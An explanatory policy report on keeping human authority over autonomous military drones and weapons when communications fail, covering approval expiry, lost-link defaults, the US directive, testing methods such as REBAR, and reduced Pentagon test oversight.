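Approval and veto both need a working link between the person and the machine, and an enemy will try to break it. Military writers use the abbreviation DDIL for communications that are denied, degraded, intermittent or limited. In *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, a study for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Daniels (2026) advises US forces to presume that they will have poor connectivity or none in most future operations. He expects jamming, cyberattacks and anti-satellite weapons to cause this. Kott (2018), of the US Army Research Laboratory, notes in *Challenges and Characteristics of Intelligent Autonomy for Internet of Battle Things* that a unit may also have to cut contact itself, keeping radio silence so that the enemy can't find it.

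Daniels thinks AI could help in these conditions, for example by keeping track of a target after a drone loses contact with its operator, or by helping a staff assemble a picture of the battle from fragmented information. But he warns that the technology is advancing faster than the rules on authority, the testing and the training that troops need before they can trust it. He asks the military to clarify who has authority over an AI system at each stage of its life. Some of his lessons on earning users' trust come from John Deere and Tesla, whose customers rarely face an opponent trying to cut their communications. Four companies, including the defence contractor Leidos, supported the study, though the Atlantic Council says it kept control of the conclusions.

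### Four ways contact can fail

| Failure | Example | How a sound decision goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Late command | An order to follow a truck reaches the patrol drone two minutes after the operator sent it | The order suits a situation that has passed |
| Stale data | The operator's map shows a truck where a scout saw it ten minutes ago | The operator makes the right choice for the wrong place, or the wrong truck |
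| One-way contact | The operator sees the drone's video, but commands don't reach the drone | The operator watches a mistake without being able to stop it |
| Complete loss | Nothing passes in either direction | The drone continues with its last order after the reason for it has gone |

Late commands can also arrive in the wrong order. Suppose an operator sends "follow the truck" at 10:00 and "return to the convoy" at 10:02, but a congested relay delays the first message until 10:03. A drone that obeys whichever order arrived last will turn round and follow the truck. It should instead obey the order sent last, so every message has to carry its sending time and the senders' clocks have to agree.

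Operators can easily mistake one-way contact for a good link, because clear video from a drone suggests that it is also receiving commands. Contact can also work only from the operator to the drone. A drone under radio silence may receive a cancellation but send no reply, so the operator can't tell whether it arrived.

### How old is the information?

The age of information is the time since the decision-maker's newest available observation was made. If a sensor made that observation at time u, its age at time t is t − u, regardless of when it arrived. Suppose a scout reports a truck's position every 60 seconds and each report takes 20 seconds to arrive. The information is 20 seconds old when it arrives and 80 seconds old just before the next report. If the link drops one report, the age reaches 140 seconds before another arrives.

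A vehicle that can move at up to 15 metres a second may be anywhere within 450 metres of its last known position after 30 seconds, and anywhere within 9 km after ten minutes. The search area grows with the square of the distance, so it becomes 400 times larger, increasing from about 0.64 to 254 square kilometres. The delay also makes the vehicle harder to identify. If there is an average of one similar truck per five square kilometres, the smaller area will usually contain no others, while the larger area will contain about 50. A drone that arrives with a ten-minute-old description may therefore find a truck that fits it but is the wrong one.

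These circles show the farthest the truck could have gone. If a planner knows that the truck has parked, or that it is on a road with no turn-offs, the planner can search a much smaller area.

A confidence score doesn't account for the age of a report. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, an account of a 2019 army conference, Brigadier General Richard Coffman asks for a "confidence factor" with everything a machine reports to a commander. If software identifies a truck with 98 percent confidence, that figure applies to the moment when the sensor took the picture. A map could also show the report's age, for instance with a circle around each mark that grows until a new report arrives.

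### Why an approval should expire

Suppose that at 14:00 a commander approves a strike on a missile launcher in an empty field, and an armed drone arrives at 14:25. By then, families fleeing the fighting may have stopped beside the launcher, friendly soldiers may have captured it, or a ceasefire may have begun. The approval was sound when given, but if it specifies only the target, it still permits the strike.

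Conditions deal with changes that the drone can observe. The commander can require that the launcher is still in the field and nobody is standing near it, provided the drone's sensors can check both reliably. The sensors cannot detect a ceasefire agreed in another country, but an expiry time limits the harm from such changes.

The right time limit for an approval depends on how fast the situation changes. If events that would cancel the approval happen at random, once every ten hours on average, the chance that at least one has happened after t hours is 1 − e^(−t/10). That is about 5 percent after half an hour and 45 percent after six hours. A commander willing to accept a 5 percent risk would set the limit at about 30 minutes. On a front where such events happen every two hours on average, the limit would be about six minutes for the same risk.

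The time limit on an approval should run from the observation it was based on, not from when the commander gave it. If a commander approves a strike at 14:00 using information that is already ten minutes old, a 30-minute limit expires at 14:20, and a drone that arrives at 14:25 is too late to strike.

### When the link drops

Lost-link behaviour is what a system is set to do when contact with its operator fails. Designers have four basic choices.

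| Behaviour | Risk to the mission | Risk to civilians | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The convoy loses its lookout, and an enemy can end any patrol by jamming it | Low, mainly from a crash on the way | Already under way |
| Wait for the link | The drone uses up fuel and time, and may be easy to find | Low while the fuel lasts | Possible if the link comes back |
| Continue the approved task | Low while the situation stays the same | For an armed drone, grows as the approval ages | Impossible until the link returns, though an expiry can end the task |
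| Continue with wider discretion | Lowest if the software judges well | Highest, because the software may choose places or targets that nobody approved | Impossible until the link returns, and people may not know where to look |

A system can have different defaults for different actions. The patrol drone can keep flying its route, keep filming and warn the convoy over its short-range radio, because none of this requires new authority to harm anyone. An armed drone could do the same with its weapons locked.

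Designers can also put the behaviours in sequence. If nine in ten interruptions end within a minute, a drone that heads home at once will abandon nine patrols unnecessarily for each interruption that lasts longer. It could instead wait for a minute, then continue its approved route, and turn back when its fuel falls to a set reserve.

Returning is a poor default for a force that expects to have no link. An article in War on the Rocks argues that autonomous weapons are increasingly critical because the US military may have to fight in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. It says policy should emphasise the judgement of the people who authorise force before a weapon is deployed. If that is the only human judgement, the conditions and expiry in the authorisation have to cover every decision a supervisor would otherwise make.

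Wide discretion is more acceptable when a system can only do damage within a small space. Kott describes defensive software that would hunt enemy malware on a vehicle's computers, mostly without human help because the communications link may be down. The software could delete files and might break the computer it was defending. Kott accepts that risk because the malware could get people killed, but he allows destructive actions only on the computer where the software resides. Designers can also confine a flying weapon to an area, though not as neatly.

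### What the US rule says

The first version of the US directive on autonomous weapons, issued by the Department of Defense in 2012, required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would engage only targets that an authorised operator had already selected. A drone that lost contact could finish an attack on a tank its operator had chosen, but it couldn't look for another one.

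The Department of Defense's 2023 replacement for that version does not contain the rule. It deals with lost links indirectly, mainly by requiring a weapon that cannot finish an engagement within its limits to break off or get further input from an operator. If the link is down, the weapon can only break off. But losing the link does not itself trigger this requirement, so a weapon that loses contact one minute into a ten-minute window may continue for the other nine.

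The directive's definitions retain much of the old rule. A semi-autonomous drone becomes an autonomous weapon if designers give it a mode in which it picks new targets after losing its link. It then needs the senior review unless an exemption or a waiver applies. Officials could approve such a drone because, as War on the Rocks points out, the directive prohibits no type of autonomous weapon.

Operator-supervised weapons are a harder case because a remote operator can't stop an engagement once the link fails. The directive doesn't specify whether the weapon still counts as supervised after that.

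In his letter on the planned revision, Gallego credits the existing directive with keeping weapons within geographic limits and allowing people to terminate their use. A weapon that loses its link can still follow an area limit stored on board, but it cannot receive an operator's stop command. A revised directive could close this gap by requiring every weapon that may lose contact to have a built-in time limit. The department could add this requirement during the yearly reviews that the White House has ordered.

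### The last stage of flight

In the war in Ukraine, much of the practical interest in autonomy concerns the last stage of a drone's flight, when jamming may cut the operator's link. The operator picks a target while the link works, and onboard software then keeps the drone heading for it. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, call this "last mile targeting" and distinguish it from weapons that are autonomous throughout an engagement. They argue that criticisms of one type of military AI often don't apply to another.

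The separation makes sense because the operator's choice is still recent when the drone strikes. If the link fails ten seconds before impact, the choice is only ten seconds old. Few approvals become wrong in that time, and an artillery crew can't recall a shell at that point either. The danger is that the software loses track of the chosen vehicle behind smoke or trees and locks onto a similar one, in effect selecting a target even if its designers meant it only to steer.

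When the last stage is longer, stale data becomes a problem again. Breaking Defense describes the US Navy's Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which a person launches at a specific ship. When the missile reaches the area, its computer has to find that ship among jamming, decoys and other vessels, some possibly civilian. A warship moving at 15 metres a second (about 29 knots) can be 9 km away after ten minutes, like the truck.

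The evidence from Ukraine is much more about effectiveness than safety. By the CSIS estimate cited earlier, AI-assisted navigation means a unit needs one or two drones, instead of five to ten, for one to reach its target. The estimate doesn't show how much of the gain comes from resisting jamming, or how often the software followed the wrong vehicle. It also doesn't show that drones can do without people for the rest of the flight. Steckler finds that drone autonomy in the US military is improving but still requires significant pilot involvement.

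### Passing on what the commander wants

Armies dealt with late orders long before they had computers. Under mission command, a doctrine with roots in the nineteenth-century Prussian army, leaders tell subordinates what to achieve and why, and leave them to decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) explains that mission command depends on the commander's intent, a short statement of an operation's purpose, method and end state. A lieutenant who has lost radio contact can use it to judge whether the last order still makes sense.

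Hepworth and colleagues think "meaningful human control" assumes that machines have little autonomy and people manage them closely. They prefer "meaningful human command", in which people set the purpose and limits and remain accountable without directing every action. But when they compare the principles of mission command with what machines can do, they answer "yes and no" for several. Mission command also includes monitoring progress, and a commander can't do that while the link is down.

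A commander's intent has to take a form that software can use. In the Breaking Defense article, Brigadier General David Kumashiro of the US Air Force suggests that commanders could express part of it "algorithmically", by adjusting the settings of everyone's AI advisers. This would give separated units the same priorities, but the settings can leave out the reason for an order. Suppose a commander wants a convoy to avoid the crowds at a town market, and the staff mark the market street as forbidden. If the market has moved one street over, software following the rule will send the convoy through the crowd, while a human driver who knew the reason would probably turn round.

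An earlier work also titled *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes a more formal method. Patients can write advance care directives that tell doctors what to do if they later cannot decide for themselves. Similarly, Devitt wants commanders to use the time they have to think and consult experts to prepare "advance control directives" that authorise an autonomous system's future actions.

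Before writing the directive, commanders would work with the system in development, trials, exercises and simulation until they were confident that it could identify legitimate targets. Simulations would slow down a fast system, such as an automatic cyber defence, so that people could examine each decision. They would speed up a slow one, such as an underwater drone on a long surveillance voyage, so that people could judge weeks of behaviour without losing concentration. If the system later did something unreasonable, investigators could compare its actions with the directive.

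Devitt presents this as a philosopher's proposal and leaves others to settle the legal requirements and operational limits. The medical comparison is also imperfect, because a patient makes choices about their own body, while a commander's directive may endanger people who never agreed to it. It still works for accountability, because in both cases someone decides in advance and puts their name to the decision.

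### What the commander did not foresee

Suppose an uncrewed surveillance boat is ordered to keep radio silence for three days, and on the second day it passes a lifeboat full of people. A human captain would see that the commander had not meant the order to cover this. The boat will call for help only if the planners thought of shipwrecks or if its software generalises well enough to recognise an exception. The planners can add lifeboats to the next directive, but they cannot list every exception in advance.

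A directive can cover some unforeseen events by referring to the system's own condition. It might require an underwater drone to surface and report if its position uncertainty exceeds 2 km, whatever the cause. That would help with one of Devitt's examples, a fleet that strays into another country's waters. Novelty detection can similarly trigger a cautious default, but it wouldn't detect that a familiar task no longer had a purpose.

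A language model could read the commander's intent in ordinary prose and apply it to events nobody listed. This is more flexible than a fixed rule, but these models can answer the same question differently each time, so two boats with the same orders might treat the same lifeboat differently. The approach is easier to defend for deciding whether to break radio silence than for deciding whether to fire.

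Patients often name a relative or friend to make decisions their advance directive doesn't cover. Commanders could similarly name someone the system can still reach. The patrol drone has lost contact with its operator but can still reach the convoy by short-range radio, so the convoy leader could have authority to change the drone's route. The leader would need training on the drone and a rule about whose orders take priority once the operator is back in contact.

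### A cancellation that cannot be delivered

Neither intent nor a detailed directive helps if the commander changes their mind and can't tell the system. Suppose 20 armed drones are out of steady contact when a ceasefire begins. Headquarters sends each one a cancellation five times, and each attempt has a 30 percent chance of getting through. Each drone then has about a 17 percent chance (0.7 to the power 5) of missing all five attempts. On average, three or four drones will not receive the cancellation, and the chance that all 20 receive it is under 3 percent. Jamming tends to affect nearby drones together, so the message may reach nearly all of them or almost none.

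Sending more messages improves the odds but never gives both sides certainty. If any scheme of messages and replies could guarantee that headquarters and a drone both know the attack is off, there would be a shortest one. The link might drop that scheme's last message without the sender knowing, so the scheme would have to work without it. A shorter scheme would then work too, which is a contradiction. Computer scientists call this the two generals' problem.

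An expiry time avoids the problem because headquarters and the drones both know it from the start. If each drone's authority to attack lasts 60 minutes and a ceasefire begins after 30, drones that haven't received the news can keep attacking for at most another 30 minutes. Headquarters could shorten that period by granting authority for ten minutes at a time and using the communications link to renew it. But then an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link for ten minutes.

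That trade-off has no general solution. A missile defence system that shut down whenever jamming blocked renewal of its authority would fail when its crew most needed it, so its authority should last longer, with tight limits on what it may engage. For weapons that search for vehicles near a town, an attack that stops too soon usually does less damage than one that nobody can stop. According to Devitt, the International Committee of the Red Cross calls for effective human supervision with timely intervention and deactivation. A weapon out of contact can't meet that demand, and having its authority expire quickly only partly makes up for the lack of supervision.

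### Separated units with different pictures

Suppose two identical patrol drones receive a report at 14:00 that a plated truck is hostile. They then lose contact with headquarters and with each other. At 14:05 one of them sees a red cross on the truck's far side and drops its warning. The other sees the truck from the near side at 14:06 and warns a convoy to keep away from it. The drones run the same software and apply the same rule, but they have different information. To the convoy, their decisions are inconsistent, and retraining the software wouldn't change that. The record of each decision should therefore include the age of the information as well as the model version.

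Outdated information can also affect people who rely on AI advice. Two platoons with the same AI adviser could receive opposite recommendations because one last connected an hour before the other. Kumashiro warned that a portable AI adviser would lose much of its value without current data from other units, and he wanted troops to practise making their own decisions while disconnected.

Designers of distributed databases face a similar choice, described by the CAP theorem. When a network splits, each part can either refuse some requests or answer them from data that may no longer match the other part's. Separated drones can likewise either wait until they agree or act on information that may conflict. Commanders can reduce the conflict by giving each drone its own sector before the mission, so that no two drones decide about the same target. This makes the group less flexible, because an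 idle drone can't help its neighbour.

When drones reconnect, a mistake can look better supported than it is. Suppose drone A raises an alarm and passes it to B, B passes it to C, and C sends it back to A without its source, so that A appears to have a second alarm. In the earlier example of a detector on a quiet road, software that counts the returned alarm as independent will report a 91 percent chance that the contact is hostile, when the correct figure is still 9 percent. Each report therefore needs to include its original source as well as its time.

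Even correctly labelled reports can be wrong. Kott points out that incoming information may contain other machines' mistakes, or falsehoods planted by an enemy through malware on a friendly device. If a system always used the newest report, such a falsehood would replace a good observation made a minute earlier. A drone that has just regained its link should compare incoming reports with its own camera footage before discarding the footage.

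## How can the three requirements be tested?

Testers can miss conflicts between consistency, adaptability and speed if they test each one separately, because a system may pass one test by using time or human help that it would not have in another. For example, a drone needs several seconds to compare a late report with its own camera footage, and it may not have that long if a truck is about to reach the road.

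### Testing the difficulties together

Suppose the patrol drone asks its operator about any unfamiliar vehicle and waits 40 seconds for an answer. If the link is down, it spends 30 seconds circling for a second look. The drone passes a trial if it makes the right decision before the deadline. The table gives invented pass rates for eight combinations of conditions.

| Vehicle | Link | Deadline | Pass rate | Covered by separate tests? |
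|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Up | 2 minutes | 99% | Yes |
| Familiar | Up | 20 seconds | 98% | Yes |
| Familiar | Down | 2 minutes | 98% | Yes |
| Familiar | Down | 20 seconds | 97% | No |
| Unfamiliar | Up | 2 minutes | 95% | Yes |
| Unfamiliar | Up | 20 seconds | 40% | No |
| Unfamiliar | Down | 2 minutes | 90% | No |
| Unfamiliar | Down | 20 seconds | 35% | No |

The separate tests change one condition at a time, and the drone never scores below 95 percent on them. If the conditions had independent effects, the pass rate with all three at their worst would be about 93 percent. It is actually 35 percent, because asking the operator and taking a second look each require more than 20 seconds, so the drone passes only when its first guess is right.

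Testers don't always have to run every combination. Four of the eight are enough to include every pair of conditions at least once:

- a familiar vehicle, link up, 2 minutes;
- a familiar vehicle, link down, 20 seconds;
- an unfamiliar vehicle, link up, 20 seconds;
- an unfamiliar vehicle, link down, 2 minutes.

Tests that cover every pair of conditions would have exposed the drone's problem, which requires only an unfamiliar vehicle and a short deadline. This method avoids more tests as the number of combinations grows. If testers add the number of vehicles as a fourth factor and use three levels of each factor, there are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen ones cover every pair. These tests can still miss a fault that appears only when three conditions coincide.

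An overall average can hide combinations of conditions that the drone handles badly. If an unfamiliar vehicle and a 20-second deadline occur together on 1 percent of ordinary patrols, failures in those cases lower the drone's overall pass rate by less than one percentage point. But an enemy who learns of the weakness can send an unfamiliar truck and jam the link at the same time, so testers should report the results for each combination separately. They should also repeat each test to measure how often identical trials produce the same decision.

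Before testing begins, someone has to turn "adaptable" into a requirement that a system can fail. *Measuring AIES Trustworthiness* (Pomales, 2025) describes how US programme offices break top-level requirements into more detailed ones for developers, and presents a checklist for judging whether these are rigorous and would make the system more trustworthy. For the patrol drone, a detailed requirement might be to warn the convoy within 15 seconds in at least 95 percent of trials with an unfamiliar vehicle and no link, while raising false alarms about no more than 2 percent of familiar vehicles. The drone in the table would fail this requirement, and its designers could respond by making it warn first and circle afterwards.

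### How much does a clean record prove?

If a system fails at random with probability p on each trial, its chance of completing n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. That chance equals 5 percent when p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large, an approximation called the rule of three. After 3,000 trials with no failures, a tester can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. This means only that a system with a higher rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of completing every trial without a failure. The true rate may be far lower.

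| Trials without a failure | Highest failure rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 14 | 19% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The top row matches the 14 flight tests of the program that kept a jet within its limits. With no failures in 3,000 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 1,000, and one failure raises it to about 1 in 630.

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how often the system makes decisions. At that rate, a fleet that makes 10,000 decisions a day could fail ten times a day. A rate of one in a million could have been enough to cause the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, and ruling it out would take about three million trials without a failure.

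The calculation assumes that the trials are independent. If testers run 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the software always gives the same answer to the same scenario, the runs count as only 30 independent trials. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 9.5 percent.

The limit also applies only to the mix of conditions in the test. Three thousand trials without a failure in good weather don't establish the same limit for fog. If testers divide the 3,000 trials equally among the eight combinations in the grid, each gets 375, and the limit for any one combination rises to 0.8 percent. With 81 combinations, each gets 37 trials, and the limit is about 8 percent. Testers with a fixed number of trials therefore have to choose between a tight limit for a few combinations and a loose one for many. It makes sense to run most of the trials on combinations in which a failure could kill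 someone or that an enemy could easily create.

### How REBAR scores a system

*REBAR* (Diller, Barnes and colleagues, 2026) describes the Reference Ethical Benchmark for Autonomy Readiness, which varies several conditions at once. DARPA funded the work, and its ASIMOV programme similarly aims to measure how ethically difficult a military task is and how ready an autonomous system is to perform it.

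REBAR breaks the department's five AI principles down until a computer can check them. In the researchers' test of a drone, this produced 43 attributes, 121 behaviours and 135 observables. An attribute is a testable criterion, such as object detection. One of its behaviours might be detecting the objects that matter to the task, and an observable under that behaviour might be detecting a particular vehicle. The levels overlap, so one attribute can count towards several principles.

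Each observable is either a pass or a fail. In the paper's example, the drone passes on vehicle detection if it detects the vehicle with a confidence above 0.35 in at least half of the camera frames where the vehicle is in view. A large language model turns a written mission description into simulator settings, which other software can expand into tens of thousands of variations.

Every observable also has a difficulty from 0 to 100, which depends on the trial's conditions, not the system's performance. For vehicle detection, the researchers use the time of day, rain, fog and the drone's altitude. They rate each factor separately and take the lowest rating as the trial's difficulty. For example, five hours from solar noon rates over 60, an altitude of 3,000 metres over 50, light fog 30 and very light rain 20, so a trial with all four conditions has a difficulty of 20.

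This minimum rule is useful in joint testing because it prevents a system from earning a high score by coping with thick fog in otherwise easy conditions. A trial can reach a difficulty of 70 only if every factor is at 70 or above.

The rule works less well for failures. A trial in the thickest fog, at the highest altitude and eight hours from noon, but without rain, has a difficulty of 10, the same as a trial at noon on a clear day with the drone flying low. A failure in the fog would look like a failure on an easy test, so readers need the separate conditions as well as the single number.

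### Two runs of the same test

Diller and colleagues explain the scoring with a small example. Behaviour A depends on observables 1 and 2, behaviour B depends only on observable 3, and the attribute depends on both behaviours. At each level, the score is the lowest among the items the system passed, and the confidence is the share of items it passed.

| Item | Run 1 | Run 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Observable 1, difficulty 30 | Pass | Fail |
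| Observable 2, difficulty 80 | Pass | Pass |
| Observable 3, difficulty 50 | Pass | Pass |
| Score for behaviour A | 30 | 80 |
| Score for behaviour B | 50 | 50 |
| Score for the attribute | 30 | 50 |
| Confidence for the attribute | 3 of 3, or 100% | 2 of 3, or 67% |

The final score is 40, the average of 30 and 50, and the final confidence is 83.3 percent, the average of the two percentages.

The system did worse in the second run but got a higher score. It failed observable 1, the easiest item, and the scoring drops failed items before taking the minimum, so the attribute's score rose from 30 to 50 while its confidence fell. If the system had failed observable 1 in both runs, it would have scored 50 with 67 percent confidence. A buyer who compared scores alone would prefer that system to one that passed everything and scored 30. It would be safer to set a minimum confidence first and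 compare scores only among the systems that reach it.

The paper's general formula has a flaw that the worked example avoids. The formula counts how many items directly below a node have a score. In the second run both behaviours have a score, so the attribute's confidence would be 100 percent. The example counts the three observables instead, which gives 67 percent and keeps the failure visible.

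"Confidence" in REBAR also differs from the 95 percent confidence in the rule of three. The 83.3 percent is a pass rate of five out of six and doesn't measure how much the result might be due to luck. It weights every failure equally, whether the drone missed a parked truck or a bystander.

### What REBAR found

The researchers tested a simple program that flies a small drone over an area to find and report assets such as a mobile radar. They ran it in 215 simulated configurations that differed in the direction of approach, how well the target was concealed, and the density and proximity of civilians. These produced 12 levels of difficulty.

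The drone was good at recognising civilians, enemy forces and objects, and it usually completed its mission, so a test that counted only completed missions would have rated it highly. But it often marked targets with civilian bystanders nearby, even at low levels of difficulty. Diller and colleagues conclude that nobody should deploy it where bystanders are likely.

This shows well why testers should measure more than mission success, but it is a fairly easy case. The conditions the paper lists for identifying or engaging a target concern the quality of the identification, such as seeing the object from several angles, and none concerns bystanders. REBAR may therefore have detected a missing safeguard, which someone could also have found by reading the design. Detecting a safeguard that fails in only a few conditions would be more impressive.

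The experiment also didn't vary message delays or deadlines, so it can't show how the drone would handle the worst combinations in the grid. Testers could add both to REBAR as factors. For instance, the latest report could be from one second to ten minutes old, and the time left could range from an hour to ten seconds. Under the minimum rule, a trial would then be rated highly difficult only if it combined an old report with a short deadline.

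REBAR could also help test consistency, because it can generate many variations of a scenario that should have the same ethical difficulty. If a system protects bystanders in some variations but not in others, testers can look for the difference that changed its decision and ask whether it should have mattered. But developing the list of attributes takes a lot of work and requires people who understand both robotics and the military task.

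### Readiness levels and trust

The US military has long rated new technology on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels, from basic principles at level 1 to a system proven in operation at level 9. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (Browne and Bailey, 2025) argues that the scale was designed mainly for hardware and can mislead buyers of AI. A model may reach level 7, which requires a prototype to work in an operational environment, and still fail on inputs unlike its training data. A single field demonstration is unlikely to include such inputs.

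Browne, of the US Air Force, and Bailey, of the National Intelligence University, propose five further criteria:

- alignment, or whether the system's behaviour fits its commanders' goals, ethical limits and rules of engagement;
- justified confidence, or whether test evidence supports relying on it;
- governance, or whether people are accountable for it and will monitor it and track its versions;
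- data readiness, or whether the training and test data suit the mission;
- human readiness, or whether users have the training and procedures to work with it.

A system would have to meet a minimum standard on all five criteria before deployment, so excellent data could not make up for untrained operators. Response time isn't one of them, but testers could include it under justified confidence. Browne and Bailey write that a 5 percent error rate might be tolerable in software that gives recommendations but intolerable in software that controls a lethal weapon. They accept that gathering enough evidence may take thousands of simulated sorties and delay deployment, but think the consequences of failure in combat justify the wait.

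The hardest part of the scheme is deciding where to set each minimum. Browne and Bailey acknowledge that deciding how much alignment is enough is partly a value judgement. They suggest that a system might pass if extensive testing finds no violation of certain constraints. By the rule of three, though, finding no violations in 300 tests is much weaker evidence than finding none in 30,000, so a useful standard would specify the number and variety of tests.

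Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute has produced a guidebook specifically for weapons through its Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation (CaTE). Mellinger, Brooks and colleagues published it on 11 April 2025, according to *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), an independent research log. The guidebook recommends ways to develop and test lethal autonomous weapons that use machine learning, and covers both the system's trustworthiness and its operators' trust in it.

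It makes sense to test the software and its operators together. Suppose a decision aid is wrong in 10 percent of cases under certain conditions. If its operators accept 80 percent of its wrong answers, the team acts on a wrong answer in 8 percent of cases. If better training or a clearer display cuts the acceptance rate to 20 percent, that falls to 2 percent, although the software is no more accurate. Testing the software alone would not reveal this difference. General questionnaires about trust may not reveal it either, and a US Army laboratory working with CaTE has looked for questions better suited to weapons in battle.

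In 2025, the Department of Defense published two guidebooks on developmental testing, which takes place while engineers are still building a system. The *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems Guidebook* reflects the current consensus among testers and includes a warning that it will probably need updates. The *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* followed in September.

### Simulation and the field

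Few test ranges could stage 3,000 flights for each combination of conditions, so testers need simulation. A simulator can also help them find the cause of a failure. REBAR, for example, can replace the drone's vision software with perfect information about where everything is. If the drone still marks a target beside a civilian, the fault is in its decision rules.

Some faults can't appear in a simulator. Diller and colleagues give the examples of an unreliable physical kill switch and hardware that an enemy can tamper with. A simulated jammer may also behave more simply than a real one. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommends real-world tests that include harsh and uncertain conditions. CNAS (2024) also recommends that test plans specify when testers will use simulation and how they will check it.

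One way to check a simulator is to run the same combination of conditions in simulation and in real flights. If a drone passes 97 percent of simulated trials but only 16 of 20 real ones, the simulator is probably too easy, because a drone with a true pass rate of 97 percent would do that badly less than 1 percent of the time. Twenty flights can reveal a poor simulator, but they can't show that a good one reproduces rare failures.

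People are harder to simulate than drones. If an operator takes 40 seconds to review a contact, 3,000 reviews take more than 33 hours, and the operator will learn a great deal during the test. Tests of human approval will therefore usually have fewer trials and looser statistical limits than tests of software. Testers can still focus on the conditions that matter most by giving tired operators several unfamiliar contacts at once and little time to decide.

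Monitoring after fielding can catch problems that testing missed, if the system records the conditions of each decision as well as its outcome. Engineers can then see how often units use the system under combinations of conditions that were rarely tested, and look for changes over time. If a fleet averages five known errors every ten days and then makes ten in the same span, chance alone would produce a total that high only about 3 percent of the time, so someone should investigate.

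Even without knowing whether a decision was right, engineers can also track late responses, requests for human help and disagreements between drones that saw the same vehicle. A rise in requests for help may mean the enemy has introduced something new.

### Who oversees US weapons tests?

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) oversees tests of major weapons. Operational tests assess whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets its technical specifications, according to *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* by the Project On Government Oversight, an advocacy group.

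On 27 May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth limited the Pentagon's operational testing office to 30 civilian posts and 15 military personnel (Department of Defense, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*, 2025). The office previously had 94 staff, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), so the order cut it by more than half. Hegseth also ended its contractor support within a week, though it could ask for some back after 60 days. He wrote that a review had found redundant and non-essential functions that hindered the rapid deployment of weapons, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

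GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, examines the effects. The table shows the office's authorised civilian posts.

| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
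| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The department had restored some posts by January 2026, but few in land warfare, which would presumably cover the autonomous artillery and combat vehicles the army wants by 2028. GAO reports that the number of weapons programmes the office oversees also fell, for several reasons, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Even so, the number of programmes per authorised civilian post rose from about 3.0 to 3.8, not counting the lost contractors.

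GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. Staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that this raised the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls. One support contract was stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months. Some staff also worried that the armed services could avoid certain tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons.

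According to the summary line of *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (Scanlon, 2026), weapons are already reaching troops with such shortfalls. GAO's summary supports only the weaker claim that the risk has grown. Undocumented shortfalls are hard to count, though, so the lack of a figure isn't very reassuring.

The test office has taken all its public reports off its website, according to *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026). Those reports could have helped outsiders judge whether testers had tried a weapon in difficult combinations of conditions or mostly in easy ones. Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected in an August letter that public reporting on the safety and effectiveness of major weapons is one of the office's most important functions.

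The department is also short of people to oversee its AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the department's Responsible AI Division had filled three of ten authorised posts by February 2026. By April, 29 of the 64 efforts in its responsible-AI plan were incomplete. A council that coordinates this work didn't meet from late 2024 until August 2025. KJZZ reports that six officials in the GAO survey of ten AI projects said their teams had identified risks in using the projects in operations, so some of the concerns that testing should address are already known.

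### Is testing a barrier?

Hegseth argued for faster adoption in *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, a memorandum dated 9 January 2026. He describes military AI as a race and writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He wants the newest commercial models in use within 30 days of public release. He lists testing and certification as possible "blockers", alongside contracting and hiring rules, and a monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that aren't in statute. In a speech quoted in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

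In the memorandum, Hegseth seeks evidence from troops, who would try new tools, report problems within days and receive updates faster than an enemy can adapt. He also wants better simulation and measures of how much AI systems contribute to missions. The department has since pointed to experience in war. In May, Stanley (2026) told the House Armed Services Committee that Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran, was proving the value of AI-enabled warfare, and that "the question now is not whether it works" but how to extend it to three million users.

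Field trials are good at finding common faults. If units use a tool 100 times a day and it fails one time in ten, they will almost certainly notice on the first day. If it fails one time in 1,000, the chance of any failure in five days is only about 39 percent. Fast feedback therefore suits planning software that people check and can easily correct, but it is a poor way to find a rare fault in a weapon, because people may first learn of the fault when it kills someone.

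Wartime success is also incomplete evidence, because the campaign tested the tools only in the conditions that Iran created. Another enemy might jam more links or use more decoys. Stanley's claim also covers a wide range of software, and the success of a tool that helps staff sort intelligence reports is little evidence that a drone can identify a plated truck by itself.

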